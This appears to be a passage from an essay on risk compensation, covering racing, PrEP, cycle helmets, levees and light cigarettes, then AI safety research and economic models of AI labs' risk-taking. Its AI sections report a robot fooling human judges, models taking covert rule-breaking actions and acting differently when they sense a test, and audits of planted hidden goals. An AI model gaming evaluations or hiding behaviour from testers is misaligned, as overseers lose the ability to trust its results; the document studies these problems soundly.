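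NASCAR introduced other safety improvements around the same time as the restraint, including energy-absorbing walls, so the restraint may not account for all of the fall in injuries. The other improvements would also have given drivers more reason to take risks. The racing results are therefore better evidence that drivers respond to protection in general than that they respond to one device by a particular amount.

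### HIV prevention

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Critics worried that people on PrEP would stop using condoms, which could spread other infections and perhaps offset some of the protection against HIV.

The early placebo-controlled trials could not test this properly. Participants in iPrEx, a large trial published in 2010, did not know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo, so they had little reason to feel protected. They did not take more sexual risks, but that is weak evidence of how people behave when they know they are taking the drug.

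The English PROUD trial, reported by McCormack and colleagues in 2016, was closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned men who have sex with men to start PrEP immediately or a year later, and the men knew which group they were in. Far fewer men in the immediate group caught HIV. Some men in that group seemed to take more sexual risks, but other sexually transmitted infections were not clearly more common there than in the delayed group. The comparison of HIV infections already includes the effect of any change in behaviour, so any compensation was much too weak to cancel the benefit.

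Behaviour changed more once PrEP became widely available. Holt and colleagues (2018) found that gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney used condoms less consistently as PrEP spread. In an Australian cohort, Traeger and colleagues (2019) found more diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections after men started taking PrEP. Most of the increase, but not all, disappeared when they adjusted for more frequent testing. PrEP users see a doctor regularly, so infections that would otherwise go unnoticed are found.

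As in racing, the protection against one harm was strong enough to outweigh considerably more risk-taking. People on PrEP could take those risks and still be less likely to get HIV, while harms it did not prevent may have increased. Condom use also depends on what partners want and what they believe about HIV treatment, so not all of its decline is a response to PrEP.

### Cycle helmets

In the best-known experiment on helmets, Gamble and Walker (2016) had adults wear either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, telling them it was a mount for an eye tracker. The participants then played a computer game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon but lost it if the balloon burst. Those wearing helmets took more risks, although a helmet could not protect them from losing money. If the result is sound, wearing safety equipment can make people bolder even when they aren't weighing the risk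 of injury, but the experiment does not show that they would ride faster in traffic.

Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) compared how fast cyclists rode with and without helmets. Cyclists who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one, while those who did not normally wear them rode at about the same speed either way. Habitual users may have slowed down because they felt uncomfortable without a helmet, so the result does not show that they sped up when they first started wearing one.

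Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of bicycle helmets and found that most did not support risk compensation. Several found that people with helmets behaved more safely. However, many of the studies compared people who choose to wear helmets with people who don't. Cautious people are more likely to choose helmets, so the review is weaker evidence against compensation than the number of studies suggests. Still, it gives little support to the idea that helmets make cycling more dangerous overall.

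Other road users might also respond to a cyclist's helmet. Walker (2007) cycled with a distance sensor and found that drivers left him less room when he wore a helmet. Olivier and Walter later reanalysed his data and disputed that helmets made dangerously close passes more common.

### Where the response was largest

Risk compensation seems to be largest where taking more risk brings a valuable reward. A racing driver who brakes later may gain a place and the money that comes with it, and a taxi driver who finishes a trip sooner can pick up another passenger. By contrast, fastening a seat belt gives someone no new reason to hurry.

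Rewards may also explain why accidents increased after NASCAR required the head-and-neck restraint, even though Elvik expects drivers to compensate little for devices that only reduce injuries. Fear of injury may be one of the main things that stop a driver from trying to pass in a race, so removing it would have a bigger effect.

This pattern is plausible but rests on few cases. Racing and taxi drivers differ from ordinary motorists in skill, experience and how much they drive, and none of these studies varied the reward while keeping the protection the same. The outcomes also differ, since the Munich result concerns crash rates and the PrEP result concerns infections.

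### Why compensation is hard to measure

Selection can hide compensation completely. Suppose cautious drivers have 8 crashes per 1,000 cars each year and other drivers have 12. All the cautious drivers buy a new safety device that protects them in a crash, then drive less carefully and have 10. A researcher who compares owners with non-owners will find that owners crash 17 percent less, although the device has led them to crash 25 percent more than before.

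The bias can also run the other way. Hoy (2023) studies who buys safety technology, and distinguishes drivers by how much effort careful driving takes them and how much they would lose in an accident. Someone with a lot to lose has a reason both to drive carefully and to buy an airbag. Someone who finds careful driving tiresome may buy one because she expects to crash. The first kind of buyer makes the airbag look more effective than it is, while the second makes it look less effective.

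Slow adjustment is another problem, as in studies of energy rebound. The seat belt data cover enough years to check for it and show no sign of it. In one analysis by Anderson and colleagues, deaths inside vehicles were 4.5 percent lower in the year a strictly enforced law took effect and 8 percent lower after four years or more, while deaths outside vehicles did not increase. If drivers had been slowly returning to a fixed level of risk, the benefit should have faded.

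Harm can also shift to people or outcomes that a study does not count. A seat-belt evaluation that covered only car occupants would miss any extra pedestrian deaths, and a PrEP trial that recorded only HIV would miss other infections. Evans heard drivers say that, without anti-lock brakes, they would have stayed at home in bad weather. The extra trips increase exposure, but a study that measures crashes per kilometre would not count them as compensation.

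Small changes in behaviour are very hard to detect but can still matter. Evans cites a study with instrumented cars in which people drove about 1 percent faster when they wore a belt. A common rule of thumb in road safety is that deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, so 1 percent more speed means about 4 percent more deaths. If belts prevent 45 percent of deaths at a given speed, the faster driving would offset about 5 percent of that benefit. Belts don't protect pedestrians, who would face the full 4 percent increase, or 200 more deaths a year in a country with 5,000 pedestrian deaths. State death totals vary too much from year to year for researchers to detect a change of that size reliably.

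Experiments can measure small changes in behaviour more precisely, but the behaviour may not carry over to ordinary life. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster on test tracks but not in NHTSA's road study. Maheshri and Winston, in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, describe this as a dilemma in which researchers can either identify what causes accidents or answer only limited questions about policy. The Munich experiment came closest to avoiding it by randomly assigning real cars to working drivers, but crashes are so rare that even its results are consistent with a wide range of possible offsets.

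### What the spike on the steering wheel shows

Drivers who would slow down for Alchian's imaginary spike on the steering wheel would probably speed up for an airbag, though this inference does not make the research unnecessary. Evans argues on his website, Science Serving Society, that people are extremely unlikely to have exactly zero response to any safety measure they know about.

Henderson gives a real example on Econlib. He was driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his young daughter asked to unfasten her seat belt to reach a book. He slowed to 55 and watched the road more carefully. His situation differs from that of a driver who has had an airbag for years, because he knew exactly when the protection would end, and slowing by about a fifth while she found a book was almost no inconvenience.

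We can learn little about ordinary protection from the spike, as a rough calculation shows. If the spike made each bit of risky driving 1,000 times as deadly and drivers cut such driving in half, that large change would imply an elasticity of only 0.1. With the same elasticity, a device that halved the danger would lead people to drive 7 percent more riskily, for an offset of 7 percent. If drivers instead responded to the spike by cutting risky driving by 97 percent, the elasticity would be about 0.5 and the offset for the same device about 41 percent.

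## Protection that seems stronger than it is: levees, light cigarettes and AI

Drivers who speed up because their brakes have improved are responding to real protection, but people may also take more risk because of protection that stops only small dangers or barely works. Total risk can then rise even if they respond mildly, because they are responding to a bigger drop in danger than actually occurred.

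### Levees and large floods

Suppose 1,000 houses stand on a flood plain. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of a small flood that costs every household $10,000, and a 1 percent chance of a large one that costs each $100,000. The expected loss is $2,000 a year per house. The town then builds a levee, a bank along the river, which halves the expected loss to $1,000 by stopping every small flood but no large one.

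| Situation | Houses | Expected loss per year | Damage from one large flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,000 | $2.0 million | $100 million |
| Levee, no new building | 1,000 | $1.0 million | $100 million |
| Levee, people know the danger has halved | 1,300 | $1.3 million | $130 million |
| Levee, people think the danger has almost gone | 3,000 | $3.0 million | $300 million |

The levee raises average losses only in the last row. In the row above it, a large flood does 30 percent more damage than it did before the levee, but average losses are still well below what they were. A record flood disaster therefore doesn't prove that building a levee was a mistake.

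People can hold wrong beliefs about a levee for decades because floods behind it are rare. Without a levee, a household that stays for 30 years has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one small flood. With the levee, only large floods get through, and the chance of seeing one in 30 years is about 26 percent.

The American geographer Gilbert White wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that floods are acts of God, "but flood losses are largely acts of man." In most places the rivers had changed little, but people had moved into their path. White noted that when a flood rises over a levee, the loss is as large as it can be, whereas reservoirs and wider channels still reduce floods they can't contain. He thought, on what he called "meager evidence", that reservoirs and channel works might attract enough building to raise average losses unless governments also managed land use.

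He worried less about building behind levees, since he thought levees caused no major changes in how cities used land. He listed New Orleans as fully protected from floods. When levees and floodwalls failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, water covered about 80 percent of the city.

White's story of two shopkeepers in an Ohio River town shows how partial protection can fail. Before the flood of 1936, one spent $200 moving his stock to higher ground. The other trusted a forecast that the water would reach five feet above his floor, and piled his goods on cases and platforms. The water rose several feet higher than forecast, and he lost $3,000 worth of goods. White concluded that an underestimate can do more harm than no forecast.

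In 1958 White and his colleagues published a study of building on flood plains. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the study found that average flood losses had kept rising although the United States had spent $4 billion on protection since 1936. Some developers started building before work on the announced defences had begun. The country was also growing, so the rise doesn't show that the defences increased losses. A history by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers credits White with demonstrating that flood defences can increase damage, which is more than he claimed in 1945.

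Ding, Lin and colleagues later measured urban growth behind levees in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, using a national database of levees and annual land-cover maps. They lined up thousands of levee systems by year of construction and compared urban growth before and after, as *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* explains. Urban land behind the levees grew 62 percent faster after construction, while urban land in the surrounding counties grew 29 percent faster. Relative to growth in those counties, growth behind the levees rose by about a quarter.

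Ding and colleagues interpret this as a change in how people saw the risk. But people may have been responding correctly to a real fall in flooding, or towns may have built levees where they already expected to grow. The study measures construction, not flood damage. The effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which Ding and colleagues attribute to federal rules on flood insurance and building.

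Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared changes in house building near new levees with changes in areas without them. Levees raised the rate of new building by more than 50 percent, an effect that faded but was still visible decades later.

If building becomes 50 percent faster, a town that would have grown by 20 percent over some period grows by 30 percent instead, and ends up with about 8 percent more houses than it would have had. If the levee halves the expected loss per house, the extra houses offset only about 8 percent of the benefit. But if large floods cause nearly all the damage and the levee prevents only 5 percent of the expected loss per house, the same 8 percent increase in houses causes backfire, meaning that total expected losses rise. The levee effect on building is well supported, but whether it increases total losses depends on the river and the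 levee.

### Light cigarettes

Light cigarettes offered hardly any protection. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission rated cigarettes using a machine that took a two-second puff once a minute. Manufacturers lowered the readings partly by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The average tar reading fell by about two thirds between the 1950s and the 1990s.

Light cigarettes gave smokers less nicotine per puff, so they took bigger and more frequent puffs than the testing machine did, and some covered the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers or lips. In a 2001 review, the US National Cancer Institute concluded that smokers who switched to these brands by choice seemed to make up for all the missing nicotine. The institute found no evidence that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

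The US Surgeon General's 2014 report went further, concluding that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. The report named filter holes as a possible cause but did not find enough evidence to say which changes were responsible. In 1981, however, the Surgeon General had reported that smokers of filtered, low-tar cigarettes got less lung cancer than smokers of older, stronger ones.

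People who smoked light cigarettes inhaled harder mostly to make up for lost nicotine, and a smoker who wants her usual dose will do this whether or not she thinks the cigarette is safer. Beliefs about safety mattered more for quitting, since many people switched to light cigarettes because they thought them healthier or a step towards giving up. Tindle and colleagues (2006) found in an American survey of current and former smokers that 37 percent of those who had used light cigarettes to reduce their health risks had quit, compared with 53 percent of those who had never used them.

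People who find it hard to quit may be more likely to try light cigarettes, so the gap probably overstates the effect. But light cigarettes were hardly any less dangerous than regular ones, so anyone who switched instead of quitting added to total harm, with little or no safety gain for other smokers to offset it.

### A false sense of security about AI

AI developers depend heavily on tests, so they can make both kinds of mistake. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe a "false sense of security problem" in alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Such work may convince company leaders, regulators or the public that the danger is low, leading them to neglect other precautions.

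A system may look aligned when it isn't, much as light cigarettes looked safer in machine tests. In one case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Developers may also fix one danger and overlook a similar one. A model that no longer gives advice on using viruses as weapons might still give such advice about other pathogens.

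Other methods may work like a levee, controlling today's systems but not more capable ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved badly in public in 2023. They think Microsoft could have improved its behavior by training it on people's ratings of its answers. But they suggest the world may be better off that Microsoft didn't, because the episode made people more aware of alignment problems without doing much harm.

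The warning's value is hard to judge. It was valuable only if it led somebody to take precautions they would not otherwise have taken, and no evidence is given that it did.

They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers do work that mainly makes them look safe. They give no measurements of how often false security occurs. Their remedies include outside audits, clear statements about whether a method will work on stronger systems, and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial if people manage these problems.

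*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* goes further, arguing that work on highly obvious safety problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of a system with an unsolved problem they understand, but they may well allow one with a problem too obscure for them to notice. Solving the obvious problems could therefore bring the release forward while the obscure ones remain.

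The conclusion depends on whether leaders would wait. Suppose a system's visible faults would cause nine serious incidents a year and its hidden faults would cause one. If the company would release the system anyway, fixing the visible faults prevents nine incidents a year. If the company would have held the system back until those faults were fixed, fixing them leads to its release and to one incident a year that would not have happened yet. Even then, waiting reduces the eventual harm only if somebody uses the time to look for the hidden faults.

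### The Climb to Armageddon

The rock-climber argument, in which a better grip only leads to a worse fall, goes further because it applies even when a safety measure works exactly as intended. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) present it in *AI Safety*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They define a failure as any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The main version of the argument assumes "certain failure", that a safety failure will happen at some point, but its other premises concern only what we should expect. The "getting worse" premise is that we should expect more harm if AI is more powerful when it first fails, and the "comparison" premise is that safety measures raise its expected power at that point. The "common decency" premise is that people shouldn't do things they expect to make matters worse.

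Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They say it doesn't apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later.

According to one reply, called Optimism, failure isn't certain because safety might improve faster than danger grows. If the chance of failure is 10 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of never having a failure is about 81 percent. Failure is certain only if the yearly chance falls too slowly or not at all.

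Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep up. Safety depends on fallible people and devices (bottlenecking). It gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision (the perfection barrier). And even if the power to protect and the power to harm are evenly matched on average, the power to harm will sometimes be greater (equilibrium fluctuation).

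These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but its size matters. If the chance of failure settled at 0.1 percent a year, failure would eventually be certain, but it would take 1,000 years on average. At 10 percent a year, it would take an average of 10 years.

The "getting worse" premise is more doubtful because it judges the whole future by the first failure. This is the objection in a group of replies called Holism. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the much bigger one on the town.

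Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of harm, a later one would do 10, and a safety measure would prevent the early one. The measure would increase expected harm only if it made the later failure more than 10 percentage points more likely than it would have been after an early failure.

| Chance of later failure without the measure | Chance with it | Expected harm without it | Expected harm with it |
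|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 11 | 10 |
| 20% | 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 25% | 3 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the later disaster is certain, so preventing the early one is worthwhile. The second row supports the argument, because an early disaster frightens people into preventing a worse one. In the last row, people use the extra time to make the later failure less likely, so the measure helps again. The measure therefore helps only if delay improves the odds enough, and the amount needed depends on how well people would have learned from an early disaster.

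Cappelen and colleagues answer the village example by suggesting that the village's destruction might lead to better protection for the town. That fits badly with the rest of their case, because the better protection would itself be a safety measure. They also suggest that AI will attract more funding if it seems safe, which could make the final disaster happen sooner. This is a real possibility, but it depends on how investors and developers behave.

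On another form of Holism, people would learn more from a more serious first failure. The paper's reply is that if safety measures are bad for one climb, they are bad for every climb. But this treats the climbs as separate, when the objection is that people learn from one to the next. On a further form, AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, a claim the paper treats as too speculative to rely on.

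The last group of replies they consider, Mitigation, covers ways to make failures less harmful instead of preventing them. They answer that the same three obstacles apply, and that mitigation might also make the timing of failures less predictable. If harm grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, while a failure equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. This increase depends on harm continuing to accelerate. They also accept that some measures could both prevent failures and soften them, as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber hold on and also let her slow a fall.

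Readers who discussed the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne on an online forum also asked whether its argument assumed its conclusion, and pointed out that it overlooks pausing AI development, a central proposal of some safety advocates. A pause doesn't fit the comparison premise, because it stops AI from becoming more powerful. The paper does mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of its argument. It therefore argues against safety work that lets development continue, not against safety policy in general.

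In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that a later paper by Cappelen and others does not show that extremely powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. Svarc was not replying to the climber argument, but if he is right, the claim that failure is certain is harder to defend.

### How to tell whether hidden faults are falling too

A shorter list of known faults is weak evidence of safety, since developers can fix only the faults they know about. Two teams that test a system separately can estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose the first team finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's 40, so its 30 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 60. Together the teams have found 50, leaving about 10 undiscovered.

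If known faults fell from one version to the next while the estimate of undiscovered ones stayed the same or rose, visible faults would be falling faster than hidden ones. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same faults, which is likely when they use similar tests.

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth team did not find it, and could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. Repeating this test with each new generation of models would show whether auditors were keeping up, at least with the kinds of faults researchers think to plant.

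The most direct evidence would come from comparing failure rates in tests with failure rates in use. If failures fell by 90% in tests but only 50% in use, anyone relying on the tests would overestimate the safety gain. AI is harder to test than cigarettes in one respect, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

In 2023, Guest and colleagues regarded AI that deliberately acts aligned during training as hypothetical. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and they found that this awareness reduced covert actions. The real safety gain may therefore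 be smaller than the drop in the tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in use. User reports can correct some of the resulting mistakes, but they arrive only after release and cover only failures that somebody notices.

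## When one AI developer responds to better safety by taking more risk

A developer can cancel a safety gain even if it correctly judges how safe its system is. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of an AI lab that has no rivals and knows exactly how dangerous its system is. In this model, when the system becomes safer, the lab often responds in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.

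In the model, *S* is the amount of safety work people have done, and *C* is how capable the lab's AI is or how widely the lab deploys it. Once deployed, the AI either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

*P* = *e*^(−*C*/*S*)

so capability lowers it and safety work raises it. If humanity survives, the outcome is worth *C* + *k* to the lab. Here *k* is the value of life without the AI, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as zero. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the lab, so every unit of *C* adds the same value by definition. The lab chooses *C* to maximise

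*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

One more unit of capability raises the value of surviving by a fraction 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of surviving by a fraction 1/*S*. The lab adds capability until these fractions are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, even a little capability is not worth the danger, so the lab deploys none and survival is certain.

The table shows the results when *k* is 1. The last column adds a limit on how much capability the lab can use.

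| Safety work *S* | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if *C* cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

Without the limit, every improvement in safety makes survival less likely. Doubling *S* from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent if the lab kept its capability at *C* = 1. Instead, the lab triples its capability and the chance falls to 47 percent, an offset of 178 percent.

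This is the rule that backfire requires an elasticity above 1. The hazard of each unit of capability is 1/*S*, and the elasticity of the lab's response is *S*/(*S* − *k*). If *k* is 1, the elasticity is 2 when *S* is 2 and 1.33 when *S* is 4. It stays above 1 however large *S* becomes, as long as *k* is positive.

If *k* is zero, the lab considers life without AI as bad as extinction. The elasticity is then 1, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent regardless of safety work. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without AI worse than extinction. It backfires if *k* is positive, when the lab has more to lose, because that lab was safe while it deployed nothing and started deploying because of the safety work.

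### The price of capability

Trammell compares the lab to a shopper who buys two goods, capability and a chance of survival. Doubling *S* lets the lab have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so safety work acts like a discount on capability. When one good gets cheaper, a shopper buys more of it, but she may buy either more or less of the second good. She will buy less of the second good if she sees the two as interchangeable.

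When *k* is zero, the lab's preferences follow the Cobb-Douglas formula, which again fixes the answer in advance. A positive *k* makes capability and survival closer substitutes, so when safety work lets the lab gain more capability for the same loss of survival, the lab accepts a lower chance of survival. Other safety work reduces how much capability the lab must give up to improve its chance of survival, such as work that protects the modest system it was going to release anyway but does little for a stronger one.

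The result also depends on the formula for survival. One reader objected that the formula makes even a little capability dangerous, whereas some useful AI surely carries no risk of catastrophe. Trammell answered that *C* = 0 can stand for the most capable system that carries no risk. He also tried the formula 1 − *C*²/*S*, in which the first increases in capability beyond that point add almost no risk. With *k* = 0, the chance of survival is again constant, at two thirds. With *k* = 1, safety work still lowers the chance of survival, but by much less than under the original formula. The chance is 89 percent at *S* = 1, 80 percent at *S* = 5 and 78 percent at *S* = 8.

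Trammell also mentions the formula *S*/(*S* + *C*) and says his results hold for it too, but working through the algebra gives a different result. Once *S* is above *k*, the lab always gains from more capability, so only an upper limit can stop it. If capability is capped at 3 and *k* = 1, the chance of survival drops from 100 to 25 percent when *S* passes 1. It then rises with every safety improvement, to 40 percent at *S* = 2 and 73 percent at *S* = 8. The model therefore supports the idea that safety work can trigger a dangerous release more strongly than the idea that further safety work keeps increasing the risk.

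The size of the offset also depends on timing. Trammell assumes that outsiders do their safety work first and the lab then responds. If the lab had already settled its plans, the work would reduce the risk by the full amount. He thinks real cases fall between the two, because developers need time to respond and the risk is lower until they do. This is partly why he expects the offset to usually be partial.

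### The upper limit on useful capability

In the last column of the table, the lab has all the capability it can use once *S* reaches 4. Beyond that point, further safety work doesn't lead it to add capability, so the chance of survival, which had been falling, rises again. Similarly, more efficient bulbs save energy once people have nearly all the light they want.

Trammell uses aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Early safety improvements led people to start flying. Later ones made each flight much safer without tempting pilots to fly recklessly, because passengers would gain only a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes. He thinks the same reasoning explains why racing drivers seem to compensate for safety improvements more than ordinary drivers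 do, since a racing driver who holds back at all may give up a lot.

He also applies it to heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol because far fewer people use it. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people. This is a guess about demand, since laws and stigma also keep people away from heroin and might remain even if it became safer.

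The offset therefore depends on how much of its available capability the lab leaves unused. With a limit of 3, the lab at *S* = 2 uses only 1, and doubling *S* produces the 178 percent offset. At *S* = 3.5 the lab already uses 2.5, and doubling *S* raises the chance of survival from 49 to 65 percent, an offset of only 23 percent.

Trammell considers a hard limit unrealistic because the lab's response would stop abruptly at the limit. He expects that making planes 1 percent safer would still lead to slightly more flying or slightly less care. It is more natural to assume that extra capability gradually becomes less valuable.

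### When the lab misjudges its safety

A lab that overestimates how safe its AI is takes more risk, as people behind a levee may, but the overestimate does not necessarily make the next safety improvement backfire. Trammell distinguishes between a lab that is wrong about how safe its AI is and one that is wrong about how much an improvement helps. The figures below apply his formulas with *k* = 1 and no limit on capability.

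| What the lab believes | Survival at *S* = 2 | Survival at *S* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 61% | 47% |
| AI is always twice as safe as it is | 22% | 17% |
| Doubling safety work makes AI four times as safe | 22% | 2% |
| Doubling safety work makes AI 1.4 times as safe | 81% | 78% |

The lab in the second row is far more dangerous than a well-informed one, but for both labs, more safety work lowers the chance of survival when *k* is positive and raises it when *k* is negative. Overestimating each improvement is worse, because the lab's response grows much faster than the real safety gain. A lab that underestimates each improvement responds less. In the last row, survival still falls slightly between *S* = 2 and *S* = 4, then rises, even though nothing limits capability. The rise is small. At *S* = 8 the chance of survival is 80 percent, compared with 88 percent if the lab had kept the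 capability it chose at *S* = 4.

### The same pattern in a model of economic growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow quickly but might kill everyone. A planner who counts everyone's welfare makes the decision, rather than a lab pursuing its own. While the AI runs, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and there is a fixed yearly risk of extinction. When the planner turns the AI off, growth and risk both stop. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which any survivors live at the new level of consumption.

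The planner weighs another year of growth against another year of extinction risk. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. If *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, the planner does best to run the AI until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* years of consumption. Suppose growth is 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on. If the risk is 1 percent, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from about 6 years of consumption to 10.

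How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, where every doubling of consumption is worth the same, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With a risk aversion of 2, it has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years. Halving the yearly risk therefore raises the total extinction risk from zero to 33 percent in the first case and to about 4 percent in the second.

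Jones's table of results stops at a yearly risk of 1 percent, but his formula can be taken further. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops when consumption reaches

*c** = (*g*/*δ* + 1) / 7

times its present level. The AI therefore runs for *T* = ln(*c**)/*g* years, and the total risk is 1 − *e*^(−*δT*). The last two rows below are calculations from Jones's formulas, not results he reported.

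| Yearly extinction risk | Log utility: years of AI | Log utility: total risk | Risk aversion 2: years of AI | Risk aversion 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

With log utility, total risk keeps rising as the AI becomes safer. This case is Trammell's model in other units. If *C* is the growth the AI provides (*gT*), *S* is *g*/*δ*, and *k* is 6, then the planner's problem is identical to the lab's, and total risk approaches the same 63 percent.

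With a risk aversion of 2, the welfare people get from consumption has an upper limit. A year of life is worth 6 units of welfare today and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. Total risk therefore peaks at about 5.4 percent, when the yearly risk is near 0.6 percent, and then falls. This gives Trammell's U-shape without a hard limit on capability.

Higher total risk is not necessarily a mistake, because at every step the planner could have kept running the AI for the same time and taken the whole safety gain as lower risk, but preferred to run it longer. When the yearly risk falls from 2 to 1 percent, expected welfare rises by about 12 percent with log utility and by 1.4 percent with a risk aversion of 2. Anyone who thinks a 12 percent gain does not justify a one-in-three chance of extinction has a good reason to doubt log utility. Jones also finds some implications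 of log utility unappealing, since it would lead the planner to accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

The choice also depends on whose welfare the planner considers. With a risk aversion of 2, the formula implies that someone with average American consumption would want the AI turned on once the yearly risk fell below 1.7 percent. The threshold would be 4 percent for someone with half that consumption and 0.8 percent for someone with twice as much. A safety gain can therefore lead to a release that poorer people welcome but richer people still consider too risky.

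The numbers illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts. Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up". The planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, a view many people would reject.

### How other benefits and costs change the choice

In a second model, Jones's planner makes a single decision about whether to use AI, and extinction either happens immediately or not at all. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, and only up to 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. The usefulness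 of an AI expected to cure diseases would have a much higher upper limit, so a safety gain would have more room to increase its use.

When the planner decides only whether to use the AI, a safety gain can raise total risk only if it brings the AI's risk below the cutoff for use. Suppose the cutoff is 29 percent and researchers reduce the risk from 35 to 28 percent. The planner now uses the AI, and total risk rises from 0 to 28 percent. Every later improvement lowers total risk by its full amount, because the planner is already using the AI.

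A stricter cutoff makes this jump smaller. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner facing a one-off risk would develop transformative AI only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28 percent, even though the AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year. This planner is far more cautious than Jones's and may wait a long time for safety work to make the AI acceptable, but developing it then adds at most 0.28 percentage points to total risk.

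The online post *'The AI Dilemma'* extends Jones's work by assuming that the economy grows 2 percent a year even when the AI is off. The planner therefore gains less by keeping the AI on. With nearly log utility and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which cuts the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

The post also considers a six-month pause that makes AI safer. In every case it examines, the planner runs the AI for longer after the pause, but total risk can still fall. In one example using Jones's simpler formula, growth is 30 percent a year, risk aversion is 2 and a safety gain cuts the yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 percent. The run lengthens from 5.0 to 5.3 years, which offsets about 60 percent of the gain, and total risk falls from 4.8 to 4.7 percent.

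Jones's 2023 model leaves out spending on safety. Jones (2025) adds it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and finds that in most scenarios it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. This is consistent with the earlier results, because a planner who uses part of a safety gain to run AI for longer still benefits from the gain. The final level of risk is therefore a poor measure of the value of the safety work.

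### The dangerous valley

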